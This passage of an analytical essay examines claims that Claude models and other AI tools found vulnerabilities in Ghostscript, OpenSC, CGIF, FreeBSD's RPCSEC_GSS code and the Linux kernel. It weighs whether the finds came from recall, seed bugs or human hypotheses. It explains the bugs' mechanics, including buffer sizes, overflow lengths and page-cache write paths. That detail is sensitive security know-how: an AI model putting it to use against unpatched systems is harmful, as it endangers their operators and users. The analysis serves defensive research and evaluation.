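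Once the model had the commit, however, little work remained. A text search for the function's name would list its callers, and comparing two of them would reveal the missing lines. Members of the same Anthropic team later wrote that a patch "provides a roadmap to the bug" (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). They were concerned with attackers who target systems that have not installed the patch, but a patch is just as useful for finding a caller that the developers forgot. The strategy was ordinary variant analysis, which the model had very likely seen described in training.

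Opus 4.6 first tried fuzzing and manual analysis, neither of which started from an earlier bug, and both failed. It succeeded only when it had an earlier bug to work from. The run is good evidence that the model could find a useful earlier bug in a whole repository on its own, but poor evidence that it could have found the new bug without one.

The Ghostscript example is also a single run. Carlini and colleagues chose their three examples to show the advantages of language models over other tools, and they do not say how often the model searched a project's history or how often that search failed to reveal a bug.

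### OpenSC and CGIF

In OpenSC, a smart card utility, fuzzing and manual analysis also failed, and the model then searched the code for functions that programmers often misuse. The Hacker News (2026) names two, `strrchr` and `strcat`. `strcat` appends one string to another without checking whether there is room. The model found code that called `strcat` several times in a row to fill a 4,096-byte buffer, and concluded that the text could overflow it. Existing fuzzers had rarely reached that line because many conditions have to hold first.

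This find had no seed bug. The model relied on a warning that most C programmers know and that a simple text search can apply. Deciding whether a particular use is dangerous takes more work, and reviewers had doubts about this one. In *Re*, posted to the oss-security mailing list, Schwartz (2026) quoted the note that accompanied OpenSC's change, which calls `strcat` "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs". He took this to mean that the maintainers saw no real bug and only wanted the reports to stop. That is a guess about their motives, but Anthropic describes a crashing file for Ghostscript and a proof of concept for CGIF, and neither for OpenSC.

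CGIF is a library for GIF images, which use a compression method called LZW. LZW builds a table of earlier sequences so that it can replace repeated ones with short codes. The table has a fixed size, and when it is full, LZW adds a "clear" code to the output. CGIF's programmer had assumed that compressed data never takes up more space than the original, which is almost always true. The model found that an image that repeatedly filled the table would produce output larger than the input and overflow the buffer. Carlini and colleagues point out that a fuzzer could execute every line and branch of the library and still miss this bug, because triggering it requires a very specific sequence of operations.

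The researchers were impressed by how the model proved the CGIF bug, but they say little about how the model first noticed it. Nothing in their account suggests that an earlier bug played a part, though one may have. Knowing about past vulnerabilities would have helped less with this find than with the other two.

### One figure for all the finds

In the total of more than 500, a caller that an old fix missed counts as one vulnerability, and so does a flaw that takes an understanding of LZW to trigger. Anthropic has not said how many were variants of earlier bugs. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the figure in March without breaking it down.

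Three published examples are too few for an estimate, particularly since Anthropic selected them. Project Zero's figures for exploited zero-days don't help either, because attackers choose bugs for different reasons.

"High-severity" is also hard to interpret. Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) that the flaws ranged from ones that could crash a system to ones that could corrupt memory. In the later work on Firefox, Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of 22 bugs high-severity. Anthropic does not mention any severity ratings by maintainers for the 500 flaws.

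### Complaints about missing details

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the results amazing on his blog, Schneier on Security, but several readers disagreed. In the comments under *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026), one reader, Max, objected that Anthropic had given information on only three of the supposed hundreds of bugs, and that the OpenSC analysis seemed invalid or at least didn't make clear how anyone could exploit the flaw.

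Anthropic had good reason to withhold most of the details, since it had only begun to report the bugs and describing unpatched ones would have helped attackers. But it could have safely published how many of the bugs Claude found by looking at past fixes.

Another commenter, Clive Robinson, argued that the model was finding only further instances of known classes of vulnerability, which a database and some rules would be enough to find. This describes the Ghostscript find fairly well. As a general objection it is too broad, because it also applies to the CGIF bug, which is a buffer overflow, and to many of the bugs that human experts find. A bug's class is a poor guide to how hard it was to discover.

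Commenters on the forum Hacker News reacted similarly. The user tznoer mocked the search for `strcat` and thought that applying an old fix to a different location did not look too difficult either. In the thread about Anthropic's post, *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days*, lebovic (2026) agreed that the post was light on details and read like marketing, but considered the model a real step up. In lebovic's own work, the model had found a vulnerability in a company's public interface after more than 100 uninterrupted tool calls.

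Anthropic had not linked to the patches, so a reader of the thread tracked them down. Two weeks later Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, also tracked them down for the oss-security mailing list. None of the three bugs appeared to have a CVE number, and only CGIF's fix was in a released version. Ghostscript's fix was in the public repository but not in its latest release, which dated from September 2025. The commit referred to bug 709080 in Ghostscript's tracker, but outsiders could not open the bug report.

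Anthropic later published a record of other Ghostscript bugs, *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript*, which gives the exact version of the code on which to test each patch.

### The wrong CVE number

The security firm Rescana's summary, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 Uncovers Critical Vulnerabilities in Ghostscript, OpenSC, and CGIF*, confuses the Ghostscript find with an older bug, CVE-2024-29510. It describes the missing bounds check correctly but gives the older bug's version numbers. It also contains bracketed notes, apparently left over from a fact check. Several begin with "DISPUTED" and describe CVE-2024-29510 as a different kind of flaw.

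OSV's *CVE-2024-29510* (2024) describes the older bug as a format string injection, in which an attacker controls the template a program uses to print text. The bug involves an output device called uniprint and became public in July 2024. It is unrelated to counting values in a font. Yet ThreatCluster's *Rescana Claude Opus 4.6 Identifies Over 500 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Libraries*, a page that collects security news, starts its timeline of the discovery with the publication of CVE-2024-29510.

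A reader of either page could conclude that the model had only rediscovered a known bug, or that attackers were already exploiting the new one, since one of the notes reports attacks on CVE-2024-29510. Rescana's advice on updates was worse, because it told users to install Ghostscript 10.03.0 or later when even 10.06.0 did not contain the fix. For OpenSC, Rescana recommended version 0.25.0 and marked that advice as verified, although Malcolm had found no fix in the newer 0.26.1.

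## Claude Mythos Preview and the FreeBSD overflow fixed elsewhere in 2007

In the Ghostscript run, Claude Opus 4.6 cited the old fix that had led it to the new bug. Two months later, Anthropic described a vulnerability in the FreeBSD operating system, CVE-2026-4747, that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. Anthropic mentioned no earlier bug, but reviewers pointed to a nearly identical function in MIT Kerberos, where developers had fixed the same mistake in 2007. The reviewers and Anthropic disagreed about what this shows about the model, which may have remembered the old bug or found the new one by reading the code.

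### Anthropic's account

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. The same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had "fully autonomously" found and exploited a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD. The flaw was in code that checks requests to FreeBSD's Network File System (NFS) server, which shares files with other computers. It let an attacker take over the server without logging in.

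By "fully autonomously", Carlini and colleagues mean that no human took part after the initial request. Their set-up worked as follows:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no Internet access.
2. The model ranked the source files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs.
3. Separate copies of the model each concentrated on one file, starting with the most promising. The prompt amounted to little more than a request to find a vulnerability.
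4. A final copy of the model judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

The researchers also asked the model for working FreeBSD exploits so they could report the most serious bugs first. It produced one for this bug after several hours and hundreds of files.

Nicholas Carlini had reported the bug to FreeBSD on 19 March. His email, reproduced in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, included a condition missing from the April post: the server must have loaded a non-standard module. He dated the mistake to 3 November 2008, when FreeBSD first added this code to its kernel, and noted that one of FreeBSD's libraries contains a copy of it. Like the post, the email does not mention MIT Kerberos. Carlini wrote that he was about 99% sure of the bug but uneasy, because such an old and simple overflow "feels like something that would have been caught". Someone had caught it in another program,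 and his unease suggests he did not know this.

### Ninety-six bytes of space

NFS clients send their requests as remote procedure calls (RPCs), messages that ask another computer to run a function. Under a protocol called RPCSEC_GSS, a message also carries a signature and a credential, a block of data that tells the server which session the message belongs to. To check the signature, FreeBSD's function `svc_rpc_gss_validate` reassembles the start of the message in a buffer on the stack. In simplified form:

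```
validate(message):
    buffer = 128 bytes
    write eight header fields of 4 bytes each    // 32 used, 96 left
    copy message.credential after them           // up to 400 bytes
```

An earlier function rejects credentials longer than 400 bytes, but nothing compares the length with the 96 bytes that remain in the buffer. A credential of the maximum length runs 400 − 96 = 304 bytes past the end. The copy is the sink, and the missing comparison is the root cause. Because the copy happens before the signature check, the sender does not need a valid signature.

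FreeBSD (2026) published an advisory and patches for all supported versions on 26 March, a week after Carlini's email. In the FreeBSD source history, the fix by developer Mark Johnston adds nine lines and removes one.

### MIT's two patches

MIT Kerberos is MIT's version of the login system also involved in the ksmbd bugs. Its administration server uses RPCSEC_GSS too. According to its *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007), Zero Day Initiative told MIT on 20 July 2007 about an overflow that Tenable Network Security had discovered.

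MIT (2007) disclosed the bug as CVE-2007-3999 on 4 September. The advisory's description would fit the FreeBSD bug almost unchanged. The function `svcauth_gss_validate` copied a credential of up to 400 bytes into a 128-byte buffer on the stack. An attacker did not need to log in and could probably run code on the machine that held an organisation's login keys.

MIT's first repair was an incomplete fix. The developer tlyu (2007), in *fix CVE-2007-3999 svc_auth_gss.c buffer overflow*, added a length check on 4 September and had to revise it the next day, because the check had not allowed for the header fields already in the buffer. It evidently compared the credential with all 128 bytes instead of the remaining 96:

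| Length of credential | Original code | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 96 bytes | fits | fits | fits |
| 97 to 128 bytes | overflows by up to 32 bytes | overflows by up to 32 bytes | rejected |
| 129 to 400 bytes | overflows by up to 304 bytes | rejected | rejected |

Yu (2007) announced the second patch in *updated patch* and thanked Kevin Coffman of the University of Michigan and two engineers at Sun for spotting the error. The error was easy to make, and a week later the Zero Day Initiative still listed only lengths above 128 bytes as dangerous, although 97 bytes were enough.

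### Two copies of a file from Michigan

The security firm Rival Security compared the FreeBSD function with MIT's and showed that the code was nearly identical. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) traces both to code written at the University of Michigan in 2000.

The source files confirm the common origin. The notice at the top of FreeBSD's vulnerable file, `svc_rpcsec_gss.c`, credits the University of Michigan and the programmer Dug Song, and gives the original as revision 1.27 of `svc_auth_gss.c`, from January 2002. MIT's file has the same copyright notice and comes from revision 1.28, from October 2002. The functions in the two files share the buffer's name, the order of the eight header fields, the line that copies the credential and most of a comment explaining the code's purpose.

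FreeBSD and MIT had each adapted the same Michigan file, and MIT repaired only its own version. FreeBSD therefore did not miss an update to code it had taken from MIT. MIT warned that other programs using its RPC library might be vulnerable, but a project with its own copy of the Michigan code was not using that library.

CVE-2007-3999 is very probably the closest known bug to CVE-2026-4747. The two have the same root cause, sink and sizes, and differ mainly in the program that contains them. The Ghostscript bugs were in two callers of one function, whereas here the function itself exists twice. "A second copy of the same bug" would be more accurate than "variant". The font bugs that Microsoft and Apple inherited from Adobe are a looser match because they were in different operations.

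As with the invented chat program and its copy, this resemblance is in the code and doesn't depend on whether Mythos Preview retained any information about the MIT bug.

### Recall or a fresh reading

flyingpenguin goes further and states that the model's training data contains the 2007 fix and that its discovery "was actually just retrieval". The first part is very likely true, although Anthropic has not published the data. MIT's advisory and patch had been on the web for more than 18 years, and every later release of MIT Kerberos includes the repaired function. The second part does not follow from the first. A model can have read about a bug in training and still find its twin by working through the code, and the blog offers no test that would tell the two apart.

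Anthropic had turned to zero-days partly to avoid this problem. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model may remember the solution to an old bug, while a zero-day cannot have been in the training data, so its discovery "must be genuine". That reasoning assumes that a bug unreported in one program is new everywhere. CVE-2026-4747 was unreported, but a description of the same mistake, with the same buffer size and limit, was public. The post also reports that when the researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux bugs, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that others had published. In their conclusion, the researchers list "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" among the reasons language models are good at this work.

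A few details of the FreeBSD find are relevant to the question, but each is weak evidence. The vulnerable file begins with the name `svc_auth_gss.c`, which is also the name of the file in MIT's advisory. If the model had any memory of that advisory, the name could have triggered it. Carlini's proposed fix enlarges the buffer, while MIT had rejected long credentials, so he and the model do not seem to have copied MIT's solution. However, his formula for the new size adds the header and the credential using the same terms as the formula in MIT's second patch. That may be a coincidence, since both formulas use standard names from this kind of code. Carlini also says he wrote the email himself, so its wording may reveal little about the model.

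The bug is simple enough that Claude Mythos Preview could plausibly have found it by reading the code afresh. A reader needs to add up the sizes of eight fields, subtract the total from 128 and look up one constant. The 2007 advisories don't give the 96 bytes of remaining space or the 304 bytes of overflow, so whoever put those figures in the report had to work them out.

A third possibility is that the model compared the vulnerable function with a repaired version in FreeBSD's own repository. By June 2025 the repository included a copy of MIT Kerberos, whose *svc_auth_gss.c* contains the repaired function with both length checks. If the container held that version of the repository, the model could have compared the two functions without relying on memory. That would have been variant analysis, as in the Ghostscript run. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this happened, but Anthropic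 has not published a log of the run.

The following experiments would help to separate recall from reading:

| Experiment | Result suggesting recall | Result suggesting a fresh reading |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the log of the run | the model brings up Kerberos before it has analysed the function | the model calculates the remaining space from the code |
| Remove the copyright notice and rename the function and its variables | the model finds the bug much less often | the model finds it about as often |
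| Enlarge the buffer so that nothing overflows | the model still reports an overflow | the model reports none |
| Add an equally simple overflow to code with no public twin | the model finds it much less often | the model finds it about as often |

None of these four experiments would be conclusive alone. A log may be as incomplete as o3's report on ksmbd, and a model that calls everything vulnerable would fail the third experiment even if it remembered nothing. Nobody has published such results for Mythos Preview. Most outsiders had no access to the model, but Anthropic could have run all four.

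A model that has read thousands of advisories may also pay closer attention to credential-handling code without recalling any particular advisory, much as an experienced auditor does. Even if Mythos Preview did recall the Kerberos bug, it still had to recognise the function under a different name in a different program and confirm that the check was missing there.

### What AISLE gave the small models

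Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, set out to show that finding this bug did not require Anthropic's strongest model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports that all eight of the small or cheap models tested detected it. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) at a time.

Fort gave these models the isolated function, explained that it handles credentials from the network, told them that the length comes from the incoming packet, and asked for an assessment. He says the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous search. The experiment shows that the mistake is easy to see for a reader already looking at the right 40 or so lines. Mythos Preview, by contrast, started with the kernel's source code and had to pick out the file.

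Some of the answers contained arithmetic errors. One model correctly said that 96 bytes were left but put the overflow at 312 bytes. Another counted two of the eight header fields twice and arrived at 88 bytes, which Fort mistakenly praises as the most precise answer. These errors look more like the result of calculating from the code than of quoting an old advisory.

A reader, Chase Brower, found that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired function. Fort then gave six models both versions, three times each. All of them flagged the vulnerable version every time, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. The reason given was usually that a negative length could get past the new check, which is impossible because the program stores the length as an unsigned number. For most of these models, a correct answer on the vulnerable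 code is therefore weak evidence that they understood the flaw.

Fort's *System Over Model* describes a better experiment. He gave six models the complete 1,653-line file without pointing to the function. A simple program had the model summarise the file, search it for bugs and then check its own findings over several rounds. The models found the overflow in 13 of 18 runs, and correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. This is good evidence that small models can find the bug by reading, if someone gives them this file. Fort argues that this condition can be met because cheap models can read every file.

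clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* tested that answer on about 50 files of FreeBSD's RPC code, using two models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Both initially missed the bug. One reported a length check that did not exist, and the other reversed its verdict between rounds. Repeated scans of the file containing the bug went much better, and the first model found it 17 times out of 17, so the misses were mostly chance. False alarms were the bigger problem. The first model's search of the 50 files ended with 30 accepted findings, of which only one was a real bug, and it was not the one the models had missed. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach the code reduced the 30 to five. Mythos Preview, by contrast, produced a working exploit, which proved the bug was real.

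These experiments do not show whether the models relied on recall, since the small models had probably also seen MIT's fix in training. One comparison suggests that recall did not help much. In Fort's second series, the same six models found another FreeBSD bug, about 26 years old and not previously reported, in 17 of 19 runs. If remembering the Kerberos bug had helped much, the models should have done better on CVE-2026-4747 than on this one. But Fort had picked the other bug because a small model had already found it, and he withheld its details, so outsiders cannot check whether it also closely matches an older bug.

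### The dispute over which Claude found it

There was also a dispute over which model found the bug. FreeBSD's advisory of 26 March credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" and gives no model version. Twelve days later, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found the bug. An earlier version of the post by flyingpenguin claimed that Opus 4.6 had found it first, which would have meant Anthropic was promoting its new model with an older model's discovery.

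The blog withdrew this claim on 21 April, after Carlini confirmed by email that he had used Mythos Preview. The model had been available inside Anthropic since 24 February, more than three weeks before he reported the bug, so he could have used it. The exact date of discovery is unknown. Anthropic's record gives 20 March, but that is the day after the report, and the time matches when Anthropic registered a digital fingerprint of the document.

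Opus 4.6 was involved only after the bug was public. On 29 March, three days after the advisory, the research group Calif.io used it to write working exploits. Carlini and colleagues mention this without naming the group, and add that Opus 4.6 had needed human guidance, despite flyingpenguin's complaint that Anthropic's launch post did not mention the work.

The short credit continued to cause confusion when FreeBSD later released two more fixes with the same wording. In *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, the FreeBSD developer cracauer was unsure whether the credit meant the public model or Mythos. Someone replied that Carlini does not usually name the version in his reports.

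According to the blog flyingpenguin, Carlini explained in a second email that his part was to write the search program, set up a FreeBSD environment, replace "Linux" with "FreeBSD" in the instructions and start the run. The blog concludes that a human pointed the model at FreeBSD's RPCSEC_GSS code. However, Carlini's reported explanation supports only the claim that a human chose FreeBSD, and according to Anthropic's post, the model ranked the files. Carlini also noted that the launch post discusses the bug in its section on exploits, and that the achievement being presented was the exploit rather than the detection.

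That is a fair reply to AISLE, whose models only had to detect the bug, but it does not address the comparison with the Kerberos bug. Neither Anthropic nor FreeBSD appears to have responded publicly to that comparison. Besides describing the exploit, the April post says the model identified the vulnerability on its own, and it draws a lesson from how long everyone else had overlooked it.

### Seventeen years without a fix

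Regardless of what the model retained from training, people had ample opportunity to find this bug first. The CERT Coordination Center's *MIT Kerberos 5 kadmind buffer overflow vulnerability* (2007) records that the centre notified FreeBSD of the Kerberos bug on 24 August 2007, before the public announcement, and still lists FreeBSD's status as "Unknown". FreeBSD's kernel did not yet contain the vulnerable code. According to FreeBSD's history, the developer Doug Rabson added it on 3 November 2008, 14 months after MIT's second patch. The bug was therefore in the kernel for a little over 17 years, as Anthropic said. Counting from MIT's fix gives more than 18 years, but the kernel did not contain the bug for the first of them.

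The import was the best chance to catch the mistake, since a search for known bugs in the original Michigan file would have turned up a recent and critical one. Later, a tool for finding copies of vulnerable code might have matched the two functions. From 2025 the repaired version was in FreeBSD's own repository. FreeBSD's copy had also missed a 2017 correction to a neighbouring function. Fort's program found this while scanning the kernel, and FreeBSD's NFS maintainer, Rick Macklem, confirmed it.

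Although the bug was related to one fixed elsewhere in 2007, finding it closed a hole that let strangers take over FreeBSD servers with this module, before any known attack. The relation matters only for what the find shows about the model. Carlini and colleagues argue that frequently audited programs have few easy bugs left, so whatever remains is hard to find almost by definition. CVE-2026-4747 is a counterexample, because it was easy to see and had survived through neglect. It better fits their other lesson, that a model can examine every important file, including those that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

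Naming the Kerberos bug would have made the report more useful. It would have removed Carlini's doubts about whether so simple a mistake could be real, and warned FreeBSD's developers about the 32 bytes that MIT's first patch failed to account for. They avoided that error anyway, since the check they added, as Fort describes it, uses the correct limit of 96 bytes. Most importantly, other projects with code from the same Michigan file would have known to check their copies.

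## Copy Fail and the Linux bugs that followed it

Anthropic named no earlier bug when it announced the FreeBSD overflow, but researchers who published a series of Linux kernel bugs in April and May 2026 referred to earlier ones freely, sometimes in a new bug's name. The first was Copy Fail, which the security company Theori found with an AI tool. Dirty Frag, Copy Fail 2, Fragnesia and PinTheft followed within weeks. Each lets an ordinary user take full control of a Linux computer through the same effect on the kernel's memory. Their causes are less alike, and people who called the bugs related often did not say whether they meant the cause or the effect.

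### The kernel's copy of a file

Reading from a disk is slow, so the Linux kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in blocks called pages. This store is called the page cache. A program that reads a file normally gets the cached copy, which all programs on the computer share. When someone with permission edits the file, the kernel changes the cached page and marks it "dirty", meaning the kernel still has to write it to disk.

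An ordinary user can read and run many files but not change them. The 2026 bugs let such a user make the kernel write to its cached copy of these files. Rice (2026), in *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*, a guide from the security firm VulnCheck, explains that the kernel does not mark the altered page as dirty. The file on disk therefore stays intact, while every program that opens the file gets the altered version. Some of these files are programs that run as root, the system's administrator, so changing a few bytes can be enough to take over the computer.

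In 2022 a bug called Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) also let users alter cached files. On their Copy Fail website, Theori's researchers put the two bugs in the same family but say they work differently.

### How three changes combined

Several of these bugs involve `splice`, a feature that moves data from a file to another part of the kernel without copying it. The receiving code gets a reference to the file's cached page, which is safe as long as that code only reads the page.

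Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, Theori's account of the bug, traces CVE-2026-31431 to changes from three different years:

| Year | Change | Consequence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Developers add `authencesn`, an encryption routine for network traffic that uses its caller's memory as scratch space | none, because only the kernel's own network code calls it |
| 2015 | Ordinary programs can send data to such routines, including cached file pages, and `authencesn` starts writing its scratch bytes just past the end of the output | none, because the file pages are in the input, which the routine only reads |
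| 2017 | To save time, the interface for ordinary programs begins to work in place, using the same memory for input and output | file pages can now come directly after the output, where the scratch bytes land |

The sink is the scratch write in `authencesn`. According to Im, the root cause is the 2017 change, which placed file pages in memory that `authencesn` could write to. The fix reverted that change but left the scratch write in place, which mattered for the next bug in the series.

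### A hypothesis in the prompt

Theori researcher Taeyang Lee had already studied the interface between ordinary programs and the kernel's encryption code while taking part in kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for Linux exploits. Lee realised `splice` could carry cached file pages into that code, and suspected researchers had paid too little attention to where such pages come from.

Theori then ran its AI tool, Xint Code, on the kernel's encryption code. The tool accepts an optional "operator prompt" with extra guidance, and Im quotes Theori's three-sentence prompt. In it, Theori named the code to examine, asked the tool to follow every path that an ordinary program can reach, and passed on Lee's observation that `splice` can deliver pages of read-only files. The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was its most severe result. It also reported other serious bugs, including another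 that gives a user higher privileges.

The search therefore started from a human hypothesis. The prompt mentions no earlier bug or patch, and according to Im, Lee had none to give the tool. A hypothesis can narrow a search as much as a seed bug does. Big Sleep's seed commit indicated only an area of SQLite, whereas Lee specified both the area and the danger in the prompt. Anyone who knows that read-only pages can get into a piece of code will look for places where that code writes.

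The tool still had to find that the file pages could end up in the output, and that one routine among many writes past the end of its output. Im writes that nobody had connected these facts in almost a decade.

Theori did not publish a log of the scan or a comparison with a scan that lacked Lee's observation, so it is unknown how much the observation helped. Theori makes Xint Code and has an interest in presenting it well, which makes its credit to Lee more believable.

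### "Found in an hour"

Many retellings left Lee out. A headline in *Copy Fail*, by the IT services company Thrive, calls it "The Bug an AI Found in One Hour". The text says that finding a bug this deep used to take months of expert work, and it dates the disclosure to 7 April, about three weeks too early. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* mentions the hour and the single prompt but not the idea in the prompt. Azerbaijan's government response team published a notice, *A critical Linux kernel vulnerability that remained hidden for nine years*, whose headline says artificial intelligence discovered the bug, while its text says the tool helped to identify it.

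Other accounts were more careful to acknowledge the researchers' role. Carnegie Mellon University's *Accelerating Vulnerability Discovery with AI* credits "AI-assisted security researchers", although it also says they needed just one hour. SC Media reported both Lee's insight and how long the scan took.

The hour covers only the scan and leaves out Lee's earlier research. Im does not say how long the team took to confirm the result. The comparison with months of expert work is uneven because some of that work had already gone into the prompt.

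Hacker News users argued over whether AI deserved credit for finding the bug. parliament32 denied that AI had found it and quoted Theori's sentence about Lee. tptacek replied that Theori is an AI security research firm. UltraSane thought that a person could have done the search much more slowly, but that people often skip such tedious work.

A Bugcrowd blog post suggests that reviewers had missed the bug because they probably examined the encryption code for cryptographic weaknesses, whereas Copy Fail depends on where a piece of memory came from and whether the kernel should write to it. If so, the discovery combined Lee's question, which was rare, with a tool that made it easy to pursue that question through a whole subsystem, and neither had uncovered the bug alone before.

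### Dirty Frag and the shared sink

Eight days after Copy Fail became public, the independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, a pair of bugs in the kernel's network code. Kim writes in *Dirty Frag* that Copy Fail motivated the research and that one of the two bugs "shares the same sink" as Copy Fail.

That bug, CVE-2026-43284, is in the code for ESP, a protocol that many company VPNs use to encrypt network packets. A packet in the kernel can refer to memory pages, including cached file pages that came from `splice`. ESP should copy such data to private memory before decrypting it. In January 2017, developers made ESP skip the copy for some packets to save time, which let it decrypt packets on top of cached file pages.

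Kim means "the same sink" literally. In the longer write-up, Kim (2026) shows that the unwanted four bytes come from the same line of `authencesn` as in Copy Fail. Theori's fix had closed one way for file pages to reach that line, but ESP was another. Administrators who had disabled the module containing Copy Fail were therefore still vulnerable.

Developers could instead have repaired the scratch write, the sink shared by Copy Fail and the ESP bug, which would have stopped both in the form Kim described. But ESP would still have decrypted file pages in place, which also writes to them. Fragnesia later exploited this, so even repairing the shared sink would not have been enough.

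The second bug, CVE-2026-43500, dates from 2023 and has a different sink. It is in RxRPC, a protocol used mainly by a network file system. The damage occurs when RxRPC decrypts the first eight bytes of certain packets in place, using a different cipher.

Antiy CERT's *Thinking of “Attack Primitive” Based on Dirty Frag Vulnerability Discovery Process*, from a Chinese security company, calls Dirty Frag a successor to Copy Fail because both give an attacker the same ability, but says they do not exploit similar defects in the code. That second claim is too strong for Dirty Frag's ESP bug, which shares a line of code with Copy Fail and came from a similar attempt to avoid copying. Tok (2026), in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*, describes the cause more generally, as the kernel working in place on shared pages without verifying that it alone owns them.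 Copy Fail and both Dirty Frag bugs share that general cause, but their specific causes are in three separate subsystems, and none of the three repairs would have fixed the other two bugs.

Copy Fail also drew other people to the same area, much as React2Shell had. Kim reported the ESP bug on 30 April, one day after Theori's announcement, and another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, reported it independently nine hours later. Two people finding the same bug so quickly suggests that an expert who knew about Copy Fail could find it without much difficulty. However, Copy Fail's fix had been in Linux's public code since 1 April, so either of them may have started before the announcement.

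### Whether AI helped to find Dirty Frag

Rice's summary says that AI helped discover both Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. The guide gives no source for this, and its sections on Dirty Frag do not mention AI being used to find it. *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia*, an opinion piece by Vaughan-Nichols (2026) for The Register, treats all three bugs as examples of what AI tools can do "with just a prompt or two".

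Other accounts credit Kim alone. An unsigned blog post, also titled *Dirty Frag*, attributes the discovery to manual auditing but likewise names no source. Antiy CERT presents the discovery as an example of what human researchers can do and machines cannot. Its report describes Kim's reasoning in detail but seems to reconstruct it from the finished result.

Kim's README explains the motivation and the relation to Copy Fail but does not mention AI. The background and root-cause analysis in the write-up don't mention it either. Kim had the experience to find the bugs by hand, since Kim's website lists ten Linux kernel vulnerabilities with CVE numbers from 2022 and 2023. Antiy CERT adds that Kim worked at Theori until 2025. Kim may still have used an AI tool, but the claim that AI helped is unsupported, and Dirty Frag should not count as an AI discovery without a statement from Kim.

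### Copy Fail 2, an n-day with a new name

On 7 May a programmer called SiCk published an exploit for the ESP bug that Kim and Chen had reported, which Linux's maintainers had just fixed in the networking developers' public code. SiCk named the exploit "Copy Fail 2: Electric Boogaloo", though that name suggests a second bug of the same kind as Copy Fail.

Kim had agreed with the Linux distributions to keep the details secret for five days while they prepared updates. The exploit ended that arrangement on the first day, and Kim published everything with the distributions' consent. Rice describes the exploit as breaking the embargo. *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026), a message to the oss-security mailing list, disputes that description. SiCk says they had no contact with anyone under the embargo and did not know of it. They started from the public commit, which the security developer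 Brad Spengler had publicly described as in the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk recognised what the commit fixed, built the exploit and credited Kim, Chen and Theori in the README.

The timeline makes this plausible. Kim had sent a patch for the ESP bug to a public mailing list on 30 April, so the embargo covered the exploit and the detailed explanation, but the fix had already been public for a week. By SiCk's account, Copy Fail 2 was an n-day built from that fix. No distribution had shipped the fix yet, so for most users Copy Fail 2 was as dangerous as a zero-day.

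### Fragnesia and a missing marker

Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) became public on 13 May. According to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*, William Bowling of the security company Zellic found it using the company's AI auditing tool. It is unclear whether either started from the Dirty Frag patch.

The bug involves a marker on which that patch relied. The kernel can mark a packet to show that its pages may belong to something else, such as the page cache. TCP, the protocol behind most Internet connections, already did this, as Chen noted in the public discussion of the patch. The patch extended the marking to other packets and made ESP check for it:

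```
esp_input(packet):
-   if the packet qualifies: decrypt in place
+   if the packet qualifies and has no marker: decrypt in place
    otherwise: copy the data first
```

The kernel sometimes merges two TCP packets to save memory. The function that does this moved the pages from one packet to the other but did not copy the marker. ESP then treated the pages as private memory and decrypted them in place. The fix, Bowling (2026), in *net*, adds two lines that copy the marker.

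Bowling's team, V12, called Fragnesia "a separate bug" but also a member of the Dirty Frag class, while The Hacker News called it a new variant of Dirty Frag. Sam James, a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, gave the most precise short description. In a message to oss-security, *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, James (2026) wrote that the page cache part was Copy Fail again, while "the actual bug is more like dirtyfrag". This description separates the effect from the cause, so it is more accurate than the nickname "copyfail 3.0" in his subject line.

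### Did the patch create the bug?

Kim gave a different account of Fragnesia's origin. In a message that Jan Schaumann quoted on the mailing list, Kim wrote that the Dirty Frag patch had "accidentally activated" the path and that the vulnerability had effectively existed for only about nine days. Help Net Security wrote in its headline that the patch "spawned" the bug. Rice wrote that the patch added a new path into the merging function, which made an old flaw there exploitable.

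The patch that Kim published does not fit this account well. Before the patch, ESP decrypted qualifying packets in place whether or not they had a marker. The patch added a condition, so it can only have reduced the number of packets decrypted this way. It did not change the merging function. ESP would therefore have decrypted a qualifying merged packet in place without its marker before the patch too. Unless another kernel change was involved, the flaw already existed and the patch failed to fix it.

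Bowling's fix lists two commits as the origin of the problem, the Dirty Frag patch and an older one about wrong checksums. Developers had used the marker for bookkeeping until the Dirty Frag patch turned it into a security check. After that, every function that lost the marker was a security hole. The nine days are better understood as the time the kernel had relied on the marker for this protection.

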